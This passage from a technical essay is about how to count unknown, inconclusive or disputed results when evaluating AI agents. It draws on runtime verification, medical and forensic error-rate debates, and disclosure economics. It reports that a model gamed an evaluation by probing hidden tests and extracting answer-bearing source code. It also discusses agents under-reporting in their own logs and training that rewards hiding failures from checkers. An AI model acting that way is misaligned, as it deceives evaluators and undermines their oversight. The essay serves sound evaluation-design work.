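| The drawer ends up closed and stays closed. | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row is close to the actual criterion 2. A robot might close the drawer and open it again, so no single frame can show whether the criterion is met. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a criterion *monitorable* if a definite verdict remains possible whatever the monitor has observed so far. "Always" and "eventually" are monitorable, but "ends up closed and stays closed" is not.

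Much of the difficulty disappears because real robot runs end. Once the robot has let go of the mug, an unbroken force log confirms that the force stayed below 20 newtons throughout the grasp. Once the run is over, the last frame shows whether criterion 2 was met. An evaluator can therefore avoid the case in the last row of the table by giving each task a definite end.

For systems that run indefinitely, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces endlessly repeated "inconclusive" results with a prediction and a confidence score. The prediction is eventually correct, and from then on the confidence keeps rising. The prediction could help an operator decide whether to intervene, but like a guess based on the robot's track record, it isn't a verdict on the evidence.

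Bollig also proves that a definite verdict never changes as more observations come in, assuming the observations are correct. A vision model can mistake an open drawer for a closed one, so a checker built on such a model needs a way to withdraw a verdict.

### Not yet known and no longer knowable

An inconclusive verdict may be temporary or permanent. It is permanent if no further observations could change it to true or false. In runtime verification, the observations that lead to a permanently inconclusive verdict are called an *ugly prefix*, and a monitor can stop once it has seen one.

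*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds two cases in between. A criterion may be unknown with no chance of a later pass, or unknown with no chance of a later failure. The force criterion in the mug run goes through three stages:

| Stage | Can it still pass? | Can it still fail? |
|---|---|---|
| During the grasp, before the gap | Yes | Yes |
| During the grasp, after the gap | No | Yes |
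| After the robot lets go | No | No |

The monitor is still needed during the second stage, because a reading above the limit would show a failure. After the release, the sensor's readings can no longer determine whether the criterion is met.

The mug's location, by contrast, is "not yet known" until someone resets the scene for the next run, which makes it permanently unknown. A laboratory that runs hundreds of attempts a day should therefore open the drawer and look before the reset, but it can report the force gap later.

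Sometimes a hidden event leaves a trace later. Bollig gives several small systems in which the observer can't see an error occur. In one, a visible signal always comes two steps after the error. In another, the signal always comes but may take arbitrarily long, and in a third it never comes. Suppose a cracked mug always starts to drip within a minute of being filled. A mug that is still dry after a minute is then intact. If the drip could take any length of time, no amount of waiting would show that a dry mug was intact, although a drip would still show that it was cracked.

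### Logs with gaps

Most early work on runtime verification assumed that the monitor receives every event. But engineers sometimes create gaps themselves, because monitoring slows a program down and they may switch the monitor off whenever it uses too much time. Bartocci (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, writes the resulting log as "a b b c – b c", where the dash stands for an unknown set of events, and reviews ways to estimate the probability that the program broke a rule during the gap. In 2011, Scott Stoller and colleagues developed one such method for gaps caused by sampling. The result is a probability, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the estimates that fill a gap in the force log.

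Other methods keep the verdict "unknown". *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) cites work by Garg and colleagues on auditing system logs that may be incomplete. David Basin and colleagues studied logs that may be incomplete or contradict each other. These auditing methods check policies such as "nobody opens a patient's file without permission" and use a third truth value when the log doesn't determine the answer.

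Some checks can still be answered when the log has a gap. In *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) treat a gap as the set of all event sequences that could have occurred in it, and carry that set through every later calculation. If the highest recorded grip force in the mug run is 13 newtons, the true peak is 13 or more. The check that the peak reached 10 newtons therefore passes, while the check that it stayed below 20 is unknown. The method also accepts imprecise values, such as a force between 11 and 13 newtons.

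All of this depends on noticing the gap. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study monitors that collect reports from several machines while an adversary can delay or suppress messages but can't forge them. They prove that a monitor for rules that depend on several machines can't have all three of these properties:

- it never reports a false all-clear or a false alarm;
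- it never answers "unknown";
- it always answers by its deadline.

The proof compares two situations that the monitor can't tell apart. Suppose two robots must never have their hands in the same drawer at the same time. Robot A reports that its hand is in the drawer, and nothing arrives from robot B. Either B kept its hand out and had nothing to report, or B reached in and its report got lost. A monitor that has to answer now, and can't answer "unknown", will be wrong in one of these situations.

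Kekatos and colleagues therefore add to each verdict a record of how complete the evidence is. A violation stands even if evidence is missing, because the reports that did arrive are genuine. "No violation" becomes "unknown" unless the monitor can account for all the evidence.

Each machine numbers its reports. If number 7 arrives without number 6, a report is missing. Numbering the readings of the mug's force sensor would reveal the two-second gap, because 100 numbers would be absent. But if the sensor stopped working permanently halfway through the grasp, no later number would arrive to reveal the loss. The sensor therefore also has to send a regular message with the highest number it has used so far. If these messages stop, the monitor marks the sensor as unavailable. Each machine needs to send only one such message per time window, however many events there are.

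In experiments with a robot swarm that used plans from a language model, the protocol gave no false all-clears during staged faults, while a simpler coordinator gave three. The guarantee depends on machines reporting their own activity honestly, a strong assumption for an AI agent that writes its own log. Kekatos and colleagues note that detecting under-reporting requires an independent witness.

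### Weighted rubrics

Many checkers that use language models don't combine criteria with "and". They give each criterion a weight and compute a score. An example is Autorubric, a free software framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, where a separate model call judges each criterion as met, unmet or CANNOT_ASSESS. The score is

score = Σ vᵢwᵢ / W₊

where vᵢ is 1 for a criterion that is met and 0 for one that isn't, wᵢ is its weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. A negative weight acts as a penalty for a mistake. The software limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, and a rubric with nothing but penalties starts at 1 and loses points.

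The user chooses what happens to a criterion that the judge couldn't assess. Take a variant of the mug run in which the camera shows the mug in the drawer (weight 5, met), the drawer is still open (weight 3, not met), and the force record has its gap (weight 2, unknown):

| Strategy | Treatment of the unknown criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP (the default) | Leaves it out of both sums | 5/8 = 0.625 |
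| ZERO | Gives it no credit | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| PARTIAL | Gives it a fixed share of the credit, here half | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| FAIL | Counts it as a failure | 5/10 = 0.5 |

With the full force record, the score would have been 0.7 if the grip stayed within the limit and 0.5 if it didn't. ZERO and FAIL both give the lower score, 0.5. SKIP is a form of imputation, although it seems neutral. It gives the same result as filling in 0.625, the average of the other criteria, for the missing one: (5 + 2 × 0.625)/10 = 0.625. But we may not be able to infer much about how hard a robot squeezes from how well it places a mug. SKIP is right for a criterion that doesn't apply, because there is no missing value to estimate.

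Autorubric blurs that distinction. It adds an "N/A" option to multiple-choice criteria but reserves it for questions the judge cannot answer, such as when an attachment is missing, which is an unknown in the terms used here. Under its instructions, the judge should also use CANNOT_ASSESS rarely, and not when it can make a reasonable inference. A judge that follows these instructions might infer from a good approach that the mug landed in the drawer.

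Giving no credit for an unknown is cautious only when the weight is positive. Suppose a penalty of 4 for exceeding 20 newtons replaces the rubric's third criterion, so W₊ is now 8. The robot scores 5/8 = 0.625 if the unknown penalty counts as zero, and (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125 if the penalty applies. A strategy meant to assume the worst has to apply the penalty, so anyone using negative weights should test how the software handles them.

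SKIP can also drop the score from 1 to 0 when evidence is lost, even though the robot did exactly the same thing. If the mug criterion is met and the other two are unknown, the score is 5/5 = 1, the same as for a perfect run. If the mug criterion becomes unknown too, no criteria are left to score, and Autorubric returns 0, the same as for a run that failed every criterion.

Other tools keep such cases separate. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a separate result for a run without a verdict. If the software can't extract a grade from a model's output, it stores the value NaN and the reason "grader_failed", according to the institute's *Scoring Policy*. *Rubrics and deterministic checks*, documentation from the web-publishing project Drupal, covers rubrics that contain other rubrics. If the inner rubric contains nothing the software can execute, the combined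 check counts as non-executable and doesn't fail the run.

Even with complete evidence, a weighted score measures how much of the task was done, while "and" tests whether all of it was. The run with the open drawer scores at least 0.5, although the robot didn't do what the person asked. If every criterion is essential, "and" is the better rule. Where partial credit makes sense, a checker can report the score together with the share of the weight that it could assess. The checker would then report "0.625, on 80% of the weight" for the example and "1.0, on 50%" for the run with only the mug in view. A run with nothing to assess would have no score.

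## Counting unknown results in a success rate

A developer who compares two agents usually wants one success rate for each, so they have to decide how to count the unknown runs. Suppose agents A and B each try 100 times to put the mug away, and A blocks the camera with its arm more often.

| Agent | Passes | Failures | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 64 | 33 | 3 |

There are four common ways to turn these counts into a rate:

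| Rule for the unknown runs | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60% | 64% | B |
| Count them as successes | 75% | 67% | A |
| Leave them out | 60/85 = 70.6% | 64/97 = 66.0% | A |
| Report a range | 60–75% | 64–67% | Undecided |

The first three rules each assume something about h, the share of an agent's unknown runs that actually succeeded. Agent A's true success rate in percent is 60 + 15h, and agent B's is 64 + 3h. The value of h may differ between the two agents.

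Counting unknowns as failures sets h to 0, as if the mug had missed the drawer every time the arm blocked the view. Counting them as successes sets h to 1. Leaving them out works like Autorubric's SKIP setting and sets h to the agent's success rate on its other runs, 0.706 for A and 0.660 for B. Leaving them out is reasonable if a radio link drops images at random, but wrong if the arm blocks the camera mostly when the robot has trouble with a badly placed mug, because the outcomes would then be "missing not at random".

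A leads B if A's 15 unknown runs include at least 5 more successes than B's 3. If 8 or more of A's unknown runs succeeded, A is ahead whatever happened in B's, and if 3 or fewer did, B is ahead. The choice of rule can change the ranking here because A has five times as many unknowns as B. If both agents had the same number, the first three rules would always rank them in the same order.

### Worst-case bounds

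The fourth rule reports everything that the hidden outcomes could make true. The economist Charles Manski developed the theory behind it around 1990, for problems such as surveys in which some people don't answer. It starts from an identity:

P(success) = P(success | judged) × P(judged) + P(success | unknown) × P(unknown)

For A this is 0.706 × 0.85 + h × 0.15. Only h is missing from the records, and it must lie between 0 and 1, so the rate lies between 0.60 and 0.75. The width of the range always equals the share of unknown runs. The difference between the agents could be anywhere from 60 − 67 = −7 points to 75 − 64 = +11 points, so we can't tell from the records which agent did better.

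This range reflects the unknown results, whereas a confidence interval describes the effect of chance in a limited number of runs. With 100 runs, chance adds roughly 9 points of uncertainty at each end of A's range. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, it would add about 1 point, but the range would still be 15 points wide because the arm would still be blocking the camera.

Assumptions can narrow the range:

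| Assumption about the unknown runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–75% | 64–67% |
| They succeeded no more often than the judged runs | 60–70.6% | 64–66.0% |
| They succeeded at least half the time | 67.5–75% | 65.5–67% |
| They succeeded exactly as often as the judged runs | 70.6% | 66.0% |

The assumption in the third row is enough to put A ahead, and it is much weaker than the one in the fourth. But the recordings can't confirm it, so accepting it would require other evidence, such as an earlier trial with a second camera. Manski called this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

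Some assumptions are easier to defend because the evaluator can make them true. Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns half of A's runs to a table with a well-placed camera and half to a table with a poorly placed one. The camera affects what the checker can see but not what the robot does, so the true success rate should be the same at both tables, apart from chance.

| Camera | Passes | Failures | Unknowns | Range |
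|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 34 | 14 | 2 | 68–72% |
| Poor | 26 | 11 | 13 | 52–78% |

If the rate is the same at both tables, it must lie in both ranges, so it is between 68% and 72%. Economists call a variable like the choice of table an *instrument*. With only 50 runs at each table, chance could shift these figures by more than the width of the final range, so the method needs many more runs.

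### Checking a random sample by hand

An evaluator can open the drawer to settle an unknown run without assuming anything about h. Each run they settle narrows the range by one run, whether it was a success or a failure. If they check 5 of A's 15 unknown runs and find the mug in the drawer in 3 of them, A has at least 63 successes and at least 27 failures, and its range shrinks to 63–73%.

Checking a random sample of the unknown runs allows a stronger conclusion. Suppose A has 600 passes, 250 failures and 150 unknowns in a larger trial. The evaluator checks 50 of the 150 unknowns at random and finds that 30 succeeded. The estimate of h is 0.6, so A's success rate is about 60 + 15 × 0.6 = 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 71% for these 1,000 runs. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the arm was in the way, because a random sample represents the unknown runs whatever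 caused them, unlike a sample of the runs that were easiest to check.

The sample has to be drawn before anyone resets the scene, and the person checking may not always reach an answer. If 24 of the 50 sampled runs succeeded, 16 failed and 10 remain unsettled, then h, the share of unknown runs that succeeded, lies between 0.48 and 0.68, and A's success rate lies between 67.2% and 70.2%, before allowing for chance. That range is still much narrower than 60–75%.

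### Scans that nobody could read

Medical researchers face the same choice when they measure the accuracy of a test. They compare it with a more reliable procedure, the *reference standard*, and calculate two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly calls positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly calls negative. When the test gives no answer, researchers still know from the reference standard who is ill. Similarly, when a checker is graded on runs that people have already labelled, the correct verdict is known even if the checker gives none.

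STARD 2015, a guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, has separate items on how researchers handled indeterminate results and missing data. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, which explains the first item, notes that up to 40% of results have been indeterminate for some tests. It recommends that researchers report how often this happened and why, for both the test and the reference standard. It also describes two extreme ways of counting indeterminate results, a worst case that treats them all as wrong (false negatives in sick people and false positives in healthy people) and a best case that treats them all as correct.

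Researchers had often ignored similar advice in the earlier version of STARD. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% had adequately reported whether they had inconclusive results.

How unknown results are counted can change a test's apparent accuracy considerably. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, examined studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed heart arteries. They found 26 studies, with 2,298 patients, that gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both without the scans that were too poor to read and with all of them counted against the test. The first author's dissertation, Schütz (2013), *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, reports that counting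 the unreadable scans against the test lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%. A positive scan went from being 9.1 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it to 4.4 times as likely. The team recommended counting unreadable scans this way, which they called *intention to diagnose*, because it gives a more realistic picture of what the scan can do for patients.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, disagreed. They analysed the same 26 studies under several rules:

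| Rule for unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count them against the test | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues argue that leaving out unreadable scans gives the right sensitivity and specificity if, among people with the same true disease status, whether a scan is readable doesn't depend on what it would have shown. In simulations that met this condition, with a tenth of results missing, intention to diagnose underestimated both figures by about 12%. The team built the condition into the data, so the simulations can't show that it holds for real scans. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which calcium deposits on a valve affected whether anyone could read the image, so results don't always go missing at random.

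The two teams are also measuring different things. The 98% sensitivity covers only readable scans. The figure of about 92% is the share of all patients with the disease whose scan detected it, so unreadable scans count as misses. A doctor with a readable scan needs the first figure, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a scanner needs the second.

The closest medical quantity to an agent's success rate is *prevalence*, the share of people who have the disease. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, 25% of people had the disease, and results were missing for 10% of people with the disease and 20% of healthy people. Leaving out the missing results gave unbiased sensitivity and specificity but overestimated prevalence by almost a tenth. By the same arithmetic, if the arm hid 10% of a robot's successes and 20% of its failures, a robot that succeeds 25% of the time would appear to succeed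 about 27% of the time. Leaving out unknown results can therefore bias the agent's success rate even when it doesn't bias estimates of the checker's accuracy.

Shinkins and colleagues say that no single rule is best and that researchers should count inconclusive results according to what happens to the patient next. In their example, 15% of CT scans for bladder cancer were inconclusive. Without those scans, 99% of positive results were correct. But patients with an inconclusive scan would still need the invasive examination that follows a positive one. Counting inconclusive scans as positive for that reason reduced the share of correct positives to 58%. Five of the 747 scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to cancer, and the researchers left these out but reported them.

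The effect persists with newer scanners. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a 2025 study of patients who might need a new heart valve, could not evaluate 78 of 285 vessels. Accuracy was 87% excluding those vessels and 66% including them.

### Cartridge cases and the meaning of "inconclusive"

The argument has been harsher in forensic science, where an error rate can determine whether a court hears the evidence. A firearms examiner compares marks on fired cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and may report *identification* (the same gun), *elimination* (different guns) or *inconclusive*.

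*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014), conducted for the Ames Laboratory of the US Department of Energy, tested 218 examiners. Each examiner received 15 sets of cartridge cases fired from new Ruger pistols. In 5 sets, all the cases came from one gun, and in the other 10, one case came from a different gun.

| True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
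|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

A false positive here is an identification when the guns were different, the kind of mistake that could convict an innocent person. Its rate depends on what happens to the 735 inconclusive answers:

| Rule for inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
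| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as wrong | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues used the first rule, dividing errors by all answers, on the grounds that the profession's guidelines make "inconclusive" an appropriate answer when the marks are insufficient. According to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025), first reports of such studies often do the same. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected to this practice in a handwriting study. The study's researchers had described inconclusive answers as neither correct nor incorrect, but had in effect counted them as correct by keeping them in the denominator. Leaving them out raised the false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%.

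In 2020, Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich accepted that some comparisons can't be settled, but argued that an inconclusive answer is an error when the marks were good enough for a conclusion. They were concerned that examiners could otherwise keep their error rate low by calling every hard comparison inconclusive. A panel of independent experts, or the majority of examiners in the study, would decide which marks were good enough. If only the unjustified inconclusives in the Ames study counted as errors, the false positive rate would be between 1.0% and 34.8%.

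Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan Vanderplas compared several rules in the same year. Besides the three in the table, they considered treating an inconclusive answer as an elimination, since either answer means the examiner did not link the cartridge case to the gun. For the Ames data, this leaves the false positive rate at 1.0% and raises the false negative rate, the share of same-gun comparisons that the examiner failed to identify, from 0.4% to 1.4%. They also distinguished between the error rate for a given true answer and the error rate for a given decision by the examiner. Of the 1,097 identifications in the Ames study, 22, or 2.0%, were wrong. A court might find that figure more useful, because it knows the examiner's decision but not the truth.

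*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024), a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that a rate starting from the decision depends on the mix of comparisons the researchers happened to choose. With equal numbers of same-gun and different-gun sets, the 2.0% would have been about 1.0%, even if the examiners had behaved the same way.

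Critics of Dror and Scurich object to calling an inconclusive answer an error. As Swofford and colleagues summarise the dispute, Biedermann and Kotsoglou argued in 2021 that two cartridge cases either came from the same gun or didn't, so there is no third possibility against which "inconclusive" could be judged right or wrong. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argued similarly that an inconclusive answer describes the evidence and makes no claim about the gun. Todd Weller and Max Morris added that a majority vote measures whether examiners agree, not whether they are right.

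The critics are right that 34.8% is a misleading false positive rate, since nobody made an identification in 735 of those 757 cases. But the concern about hard comparisons applies whether or not inconclusive answers are called errors. Swofford and colleagues illustrate it with a method that always answers "inconclusive", which is useless but has the same error rate of zero as a method that is always right. They propose publishing the full table of two possible truths and three possible answers, because readers can't reconstruct it from any pair of error rates.

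The full Ames table shows that examiners answered "inconclusive" for 33.7% of the different-gun sets but only 1.0% of the same-gun sets, a difference that none of the three error rates reveals. An inconclusive answer in that study was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found a pattern in the same direction and concluded that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence. If an agent's unknown runs were split as unevenly between successes and failures, leaving them out would badly bias its success rate.

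Part of the imbalance probably comes from differences between examiners rather than from the marks. Of the 218 examiners, 96 never answered "inconclusive" for a different-gun set, and 45 gave that answer for all ten, producing about 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. Some participants told Baldwin and colleagues that they could not report an elimination when both guns were the same model and had fired the same ammunition. A checker's unknowns can likewise depend on the wording of its instructions as well as on what the camera recorded.

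The dispute continued over a larger study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, reported false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. *A call for open science in forensics* objected that well over 40% of the answers were inconclusive, and that each examiner's personal threshold for answering "inconclusive" affects the measured accuracy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a recent proficiency test with a false positive rate of nearly 20%, and say that the meaning of such a result depends partly on the scoring rules.

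Forensic researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether an inconclusive result is justified or evasive. Evaluators of AI agents can do this more easily, because they can compare paired recordings, one blocked and one clear, instead of voting on which abstentions were necessary.

### Three estimates for one model

Evaluators sometimes have to choose a counting rule even when they can see everything that happened. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one case it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained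 the expected answer.

| Rule for the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out was especially damaging because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon. Leaving out unknown runs changed A's score by about 11 points in the mug example, but it multiplied the estimate by six here.

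These outcomes were seen but disputed, like the drawer that stood 4 millimetres open. How to count them depends on what the success rate is for. A developer who wants to know how much work the model can complete within the rules has a reason to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model can achieve by any means may want to count it as success.

Cheating does resemble a blocked camera in one way, because it hides whether the model could have solved the task honestly. If the success rate is meant to measure honest ability, using the first rule means assuming that the model never could, and using the third means assuming that it always could. Running the same tasks again with the loopholes closed would provide evidence. METR instead concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly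 beyond the state of the art.

### What a report should state

If a report gives the number of runs with each verdict, a reader can recompute the success rate under any rule. For A, a reader can calculate every figure in the second table of this section from the 60 passes, 25 failures and 15 unknowns, but can't recover those counts from "70.6%" alone. Check errors, inapplicable criteria and disputed outcomes such as cheating need separate counts, because a reader may want to treat them differently from unknowns.

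The report should also give the reason for each unknown, as medical researchers should under STARD. If the arm blocked the camera in 11 of A's unknown runs and the force sensor dropped out in the other 4, a reader can judge whether either cause is likely to depend on whether the run succeeded. If someone checked a sample by hand, the report should include how they chose it, how many runs they settled and what they found.

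Finally, it should name the rule behind the headline figure and say whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results, since either agent could otherwise be made to win. For A, the entry might read:

> Of 100 runs, 60 passed, 25 failed and 15 were unknown. The camera was blocked in 11 of the unknown runs, and force data was missing in the other 4. There were no check errors. The success rate was 60%, with unknowns counted as failures under a rule fixed before the trial. It could be as high as 75% if all the unknown runs succeeded.

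## Whether an unknown result should count against the agent

The sample entry for agent A counted its 15 unknown runs as failures without changing any verdict. A verdict describes what the evidence shows, while a *default rule* determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Courts make the same distinction through the burden of proof, so acquitting someone for lack of evidence doesn't mean finding them innocent.

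Some systems that run agents build the separation into their software. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, a verifier judges whether the evidence satisfies a step's conditions, and a separate "commit gate" decides whether that verdict may change the task's record. *ADF-EA* (2026) has separate verdicts for an unsatisfied requirement, insufficient evidence and an unknown state, and the combined verdict determines whether the agent's progress counts. With the mug hidden, neither system would mark the task complete or record that the robot had missed the drawer.

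Many checkers instead count an unknown as a failure, as Sauron does by marking it UNMET. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The agent can usually make its work visible.
2. If an unknown costs the agent nothing, training favours work that nobody can check.
3. A false pass does more harm than a false fail.

### Can the agent show its work?

In the mug run, the robot could have pulled its arm back before closing the drawer so that the camera could see inside. But the robot could do nothing about the force sensor, which stopped sending data because of a loose cable. The first premise therefore holds for the unknown criterion that depended on the camera, but not for the one that depended on the force sensor.

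Counting an unknown result against the agent is justified in more cases on a phone, where the agent can nearly always open a screen that displays the result. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained phone agents to prove their own success. At the end of a task, the agent submits one to three pieces of evidence, each an action and the screen content that followed. It can't submit a written summary as evidence, because it would have an incentive to leave out its failures. If nothing in the run proves success, the agent may take extra steps to create proof. For example, after clicking "Add extension" in a browser, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar, since the dialog box closing proves little.

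A language model then judges the evidence without seeing the rest of the run. Its instructions put the burden of proof on the agent: "What is not shown in the evidence is assumed not to have happened." The agent fails if the evidence is blurry or incomplete. The model judges each submission three times, and the agent must pass at least twice.

The reward has more levels than the verdict. Relevant evidence earns 0.2, and proof of success earns another 0.8. If the task was to turn off Wi-Fi, a screen showing Wi-Fi still on earns the 0.2, so an agent does better by showing a failure than by submitting something irrelevant. But a relevant screen that leaves the outcome unclear earns the same 0.2 as a proven failure.

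Cai and colleagues trained four models on 726 tasks and tested them on 138 others from AndroidLab, a benchmark with nine apps. The table gives the success rates:

| Model | Prompting only | Fine-tuned on existing examples | Fine-tuned on examples with evidence | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
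| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The best of these matched DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model that scored 36.2% with prompting alone. A different language model graded the tests from complete runs, which makes it less likely that the agents had only learned to get high scores from the judge used in training.

The results show that agents can learn under a strict burden of proof, but they don't show that the strictness helped, because no comparison group trained with a more lenient rule for unclear evidence. The new fine-tuning examples also came from stronger models, which may explain part of the gain over the existing examples. The agents read a text description of each screen, so nothing could block their view the way a robot's arm might.

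The strict rule also penalizes honesty. An agent that reports that a task is impossible fails immediately, whatever its evidence, because the judge is instructed to assume that the agent just didn't find the right screen. That assumption may usually be correct in AndroidLab, but in ordinary use some tasks really are impossible, and an agent trained under this rule would have no reason to say so.

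Even if the agent could supply the proof, the checker may be able to get it instead. VeriCUA, the checker from Sun and colleagues, does this by querying a live device. The agent is better placed to record something brief, such as a grasp, but a checker can inspect lasting results later, such as a saved file or a mug in a drawer, and has no stake in the answer.

### What training does with unknown runs

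To test the second premise, suppose a robot tries three ways of putting the mug away, ten times each. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The trainer can also score unknown runs 0 or leave them out.

| Approach | True successes | Seen to succeed | Seen to fail | Unknown | Average reward if unknowns earn 0 | Average reward if unknowns are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stays clear of the camera | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
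| The arm mostly hides failures | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| The arm blocks the view at random | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Leaving out the unknowns makes the worst approach look the best, which is the danger described in the second premise. Scoring them 0 corrects this but makes the best approach look the worst. The premise therefore holds when hidden runs tend to be failures, but not when the arm hides successes and failures alike. To choose a rule, the trainer has to know whether a hidden result makes failure more likely.

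### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a version of this question, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and decides whether to reveal it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, studied this idea with a laboratory game. A sender learns a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more if the guess is high, and the receiver earns more if it is accurate.

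Suppose a sender has a score from 1 to 5, can either prove it or stay silent, and wants the receiver to think it is high. A sender with a 5 will reveal it. Silence then implies a score of 4 at most, so a sender with a 4 gains by revealing it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and 2, which leaves only a sender with a 1 with nothing to gain by revealing its score. Economists call this *unravelling*. It supports counting an unknown result as a failure by default, because an agent that could have proved its success and didn't has probably failed.

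The players only partly behaved this way. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers, but some withheld middling ones and profited because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round. With less feedback, they did so much more slowly, if at all. An evaluator who routinely leaves out unknown runs and never checks any by hand could similarly overestimate an agent for years.

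Unravelling also requires the receiver to know that the sender has something to reveal. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives one reason why managers might withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. Investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news, so investors can't assume the worst about everyone who is silent.

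Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation for how bad the news must be before a manager withholds it. If disclosure is free, it reduces to

q(μ − τ) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral taken up to τ

Here q is the chance of having nothing to show, μ is the average quality, τ is the quality below which the manager stays silent, and F(x) is the share of cases with quality below x.

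Suppose an agent's runs have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the agent chooses which recordings to submit. The equation then gives τ = 100√q / (1 + √q):

| Recordings lost by accident | Threshold τ | Recordings withheld, per 100 runs | Average score of all runs without a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | No such runs |
| 4% | 16.7 | 16 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 33.3 | 25 | 33.3 |

If the recording equipment never fails, a missing recording implies the worst, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result. If the equipment sometimes fails, a missing recording still suggests a run below the overall average of 50, but not necessarily the worst. The more often the equipment fails, the less a missing recording counts against the agent.

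An accidental occlusion fits Dye's case because the robot's arm may have covered the camera for reasons unrelated to the mug, and the robot cannot prove this. The theory matters even if the robot has no strategy, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. An evaluator can look for this effect with a second camera whose images never influence the reward. If runs with a blocked view become more common during training, or fail more often than runs with a clear view, a blocked view has become evidence of failure.

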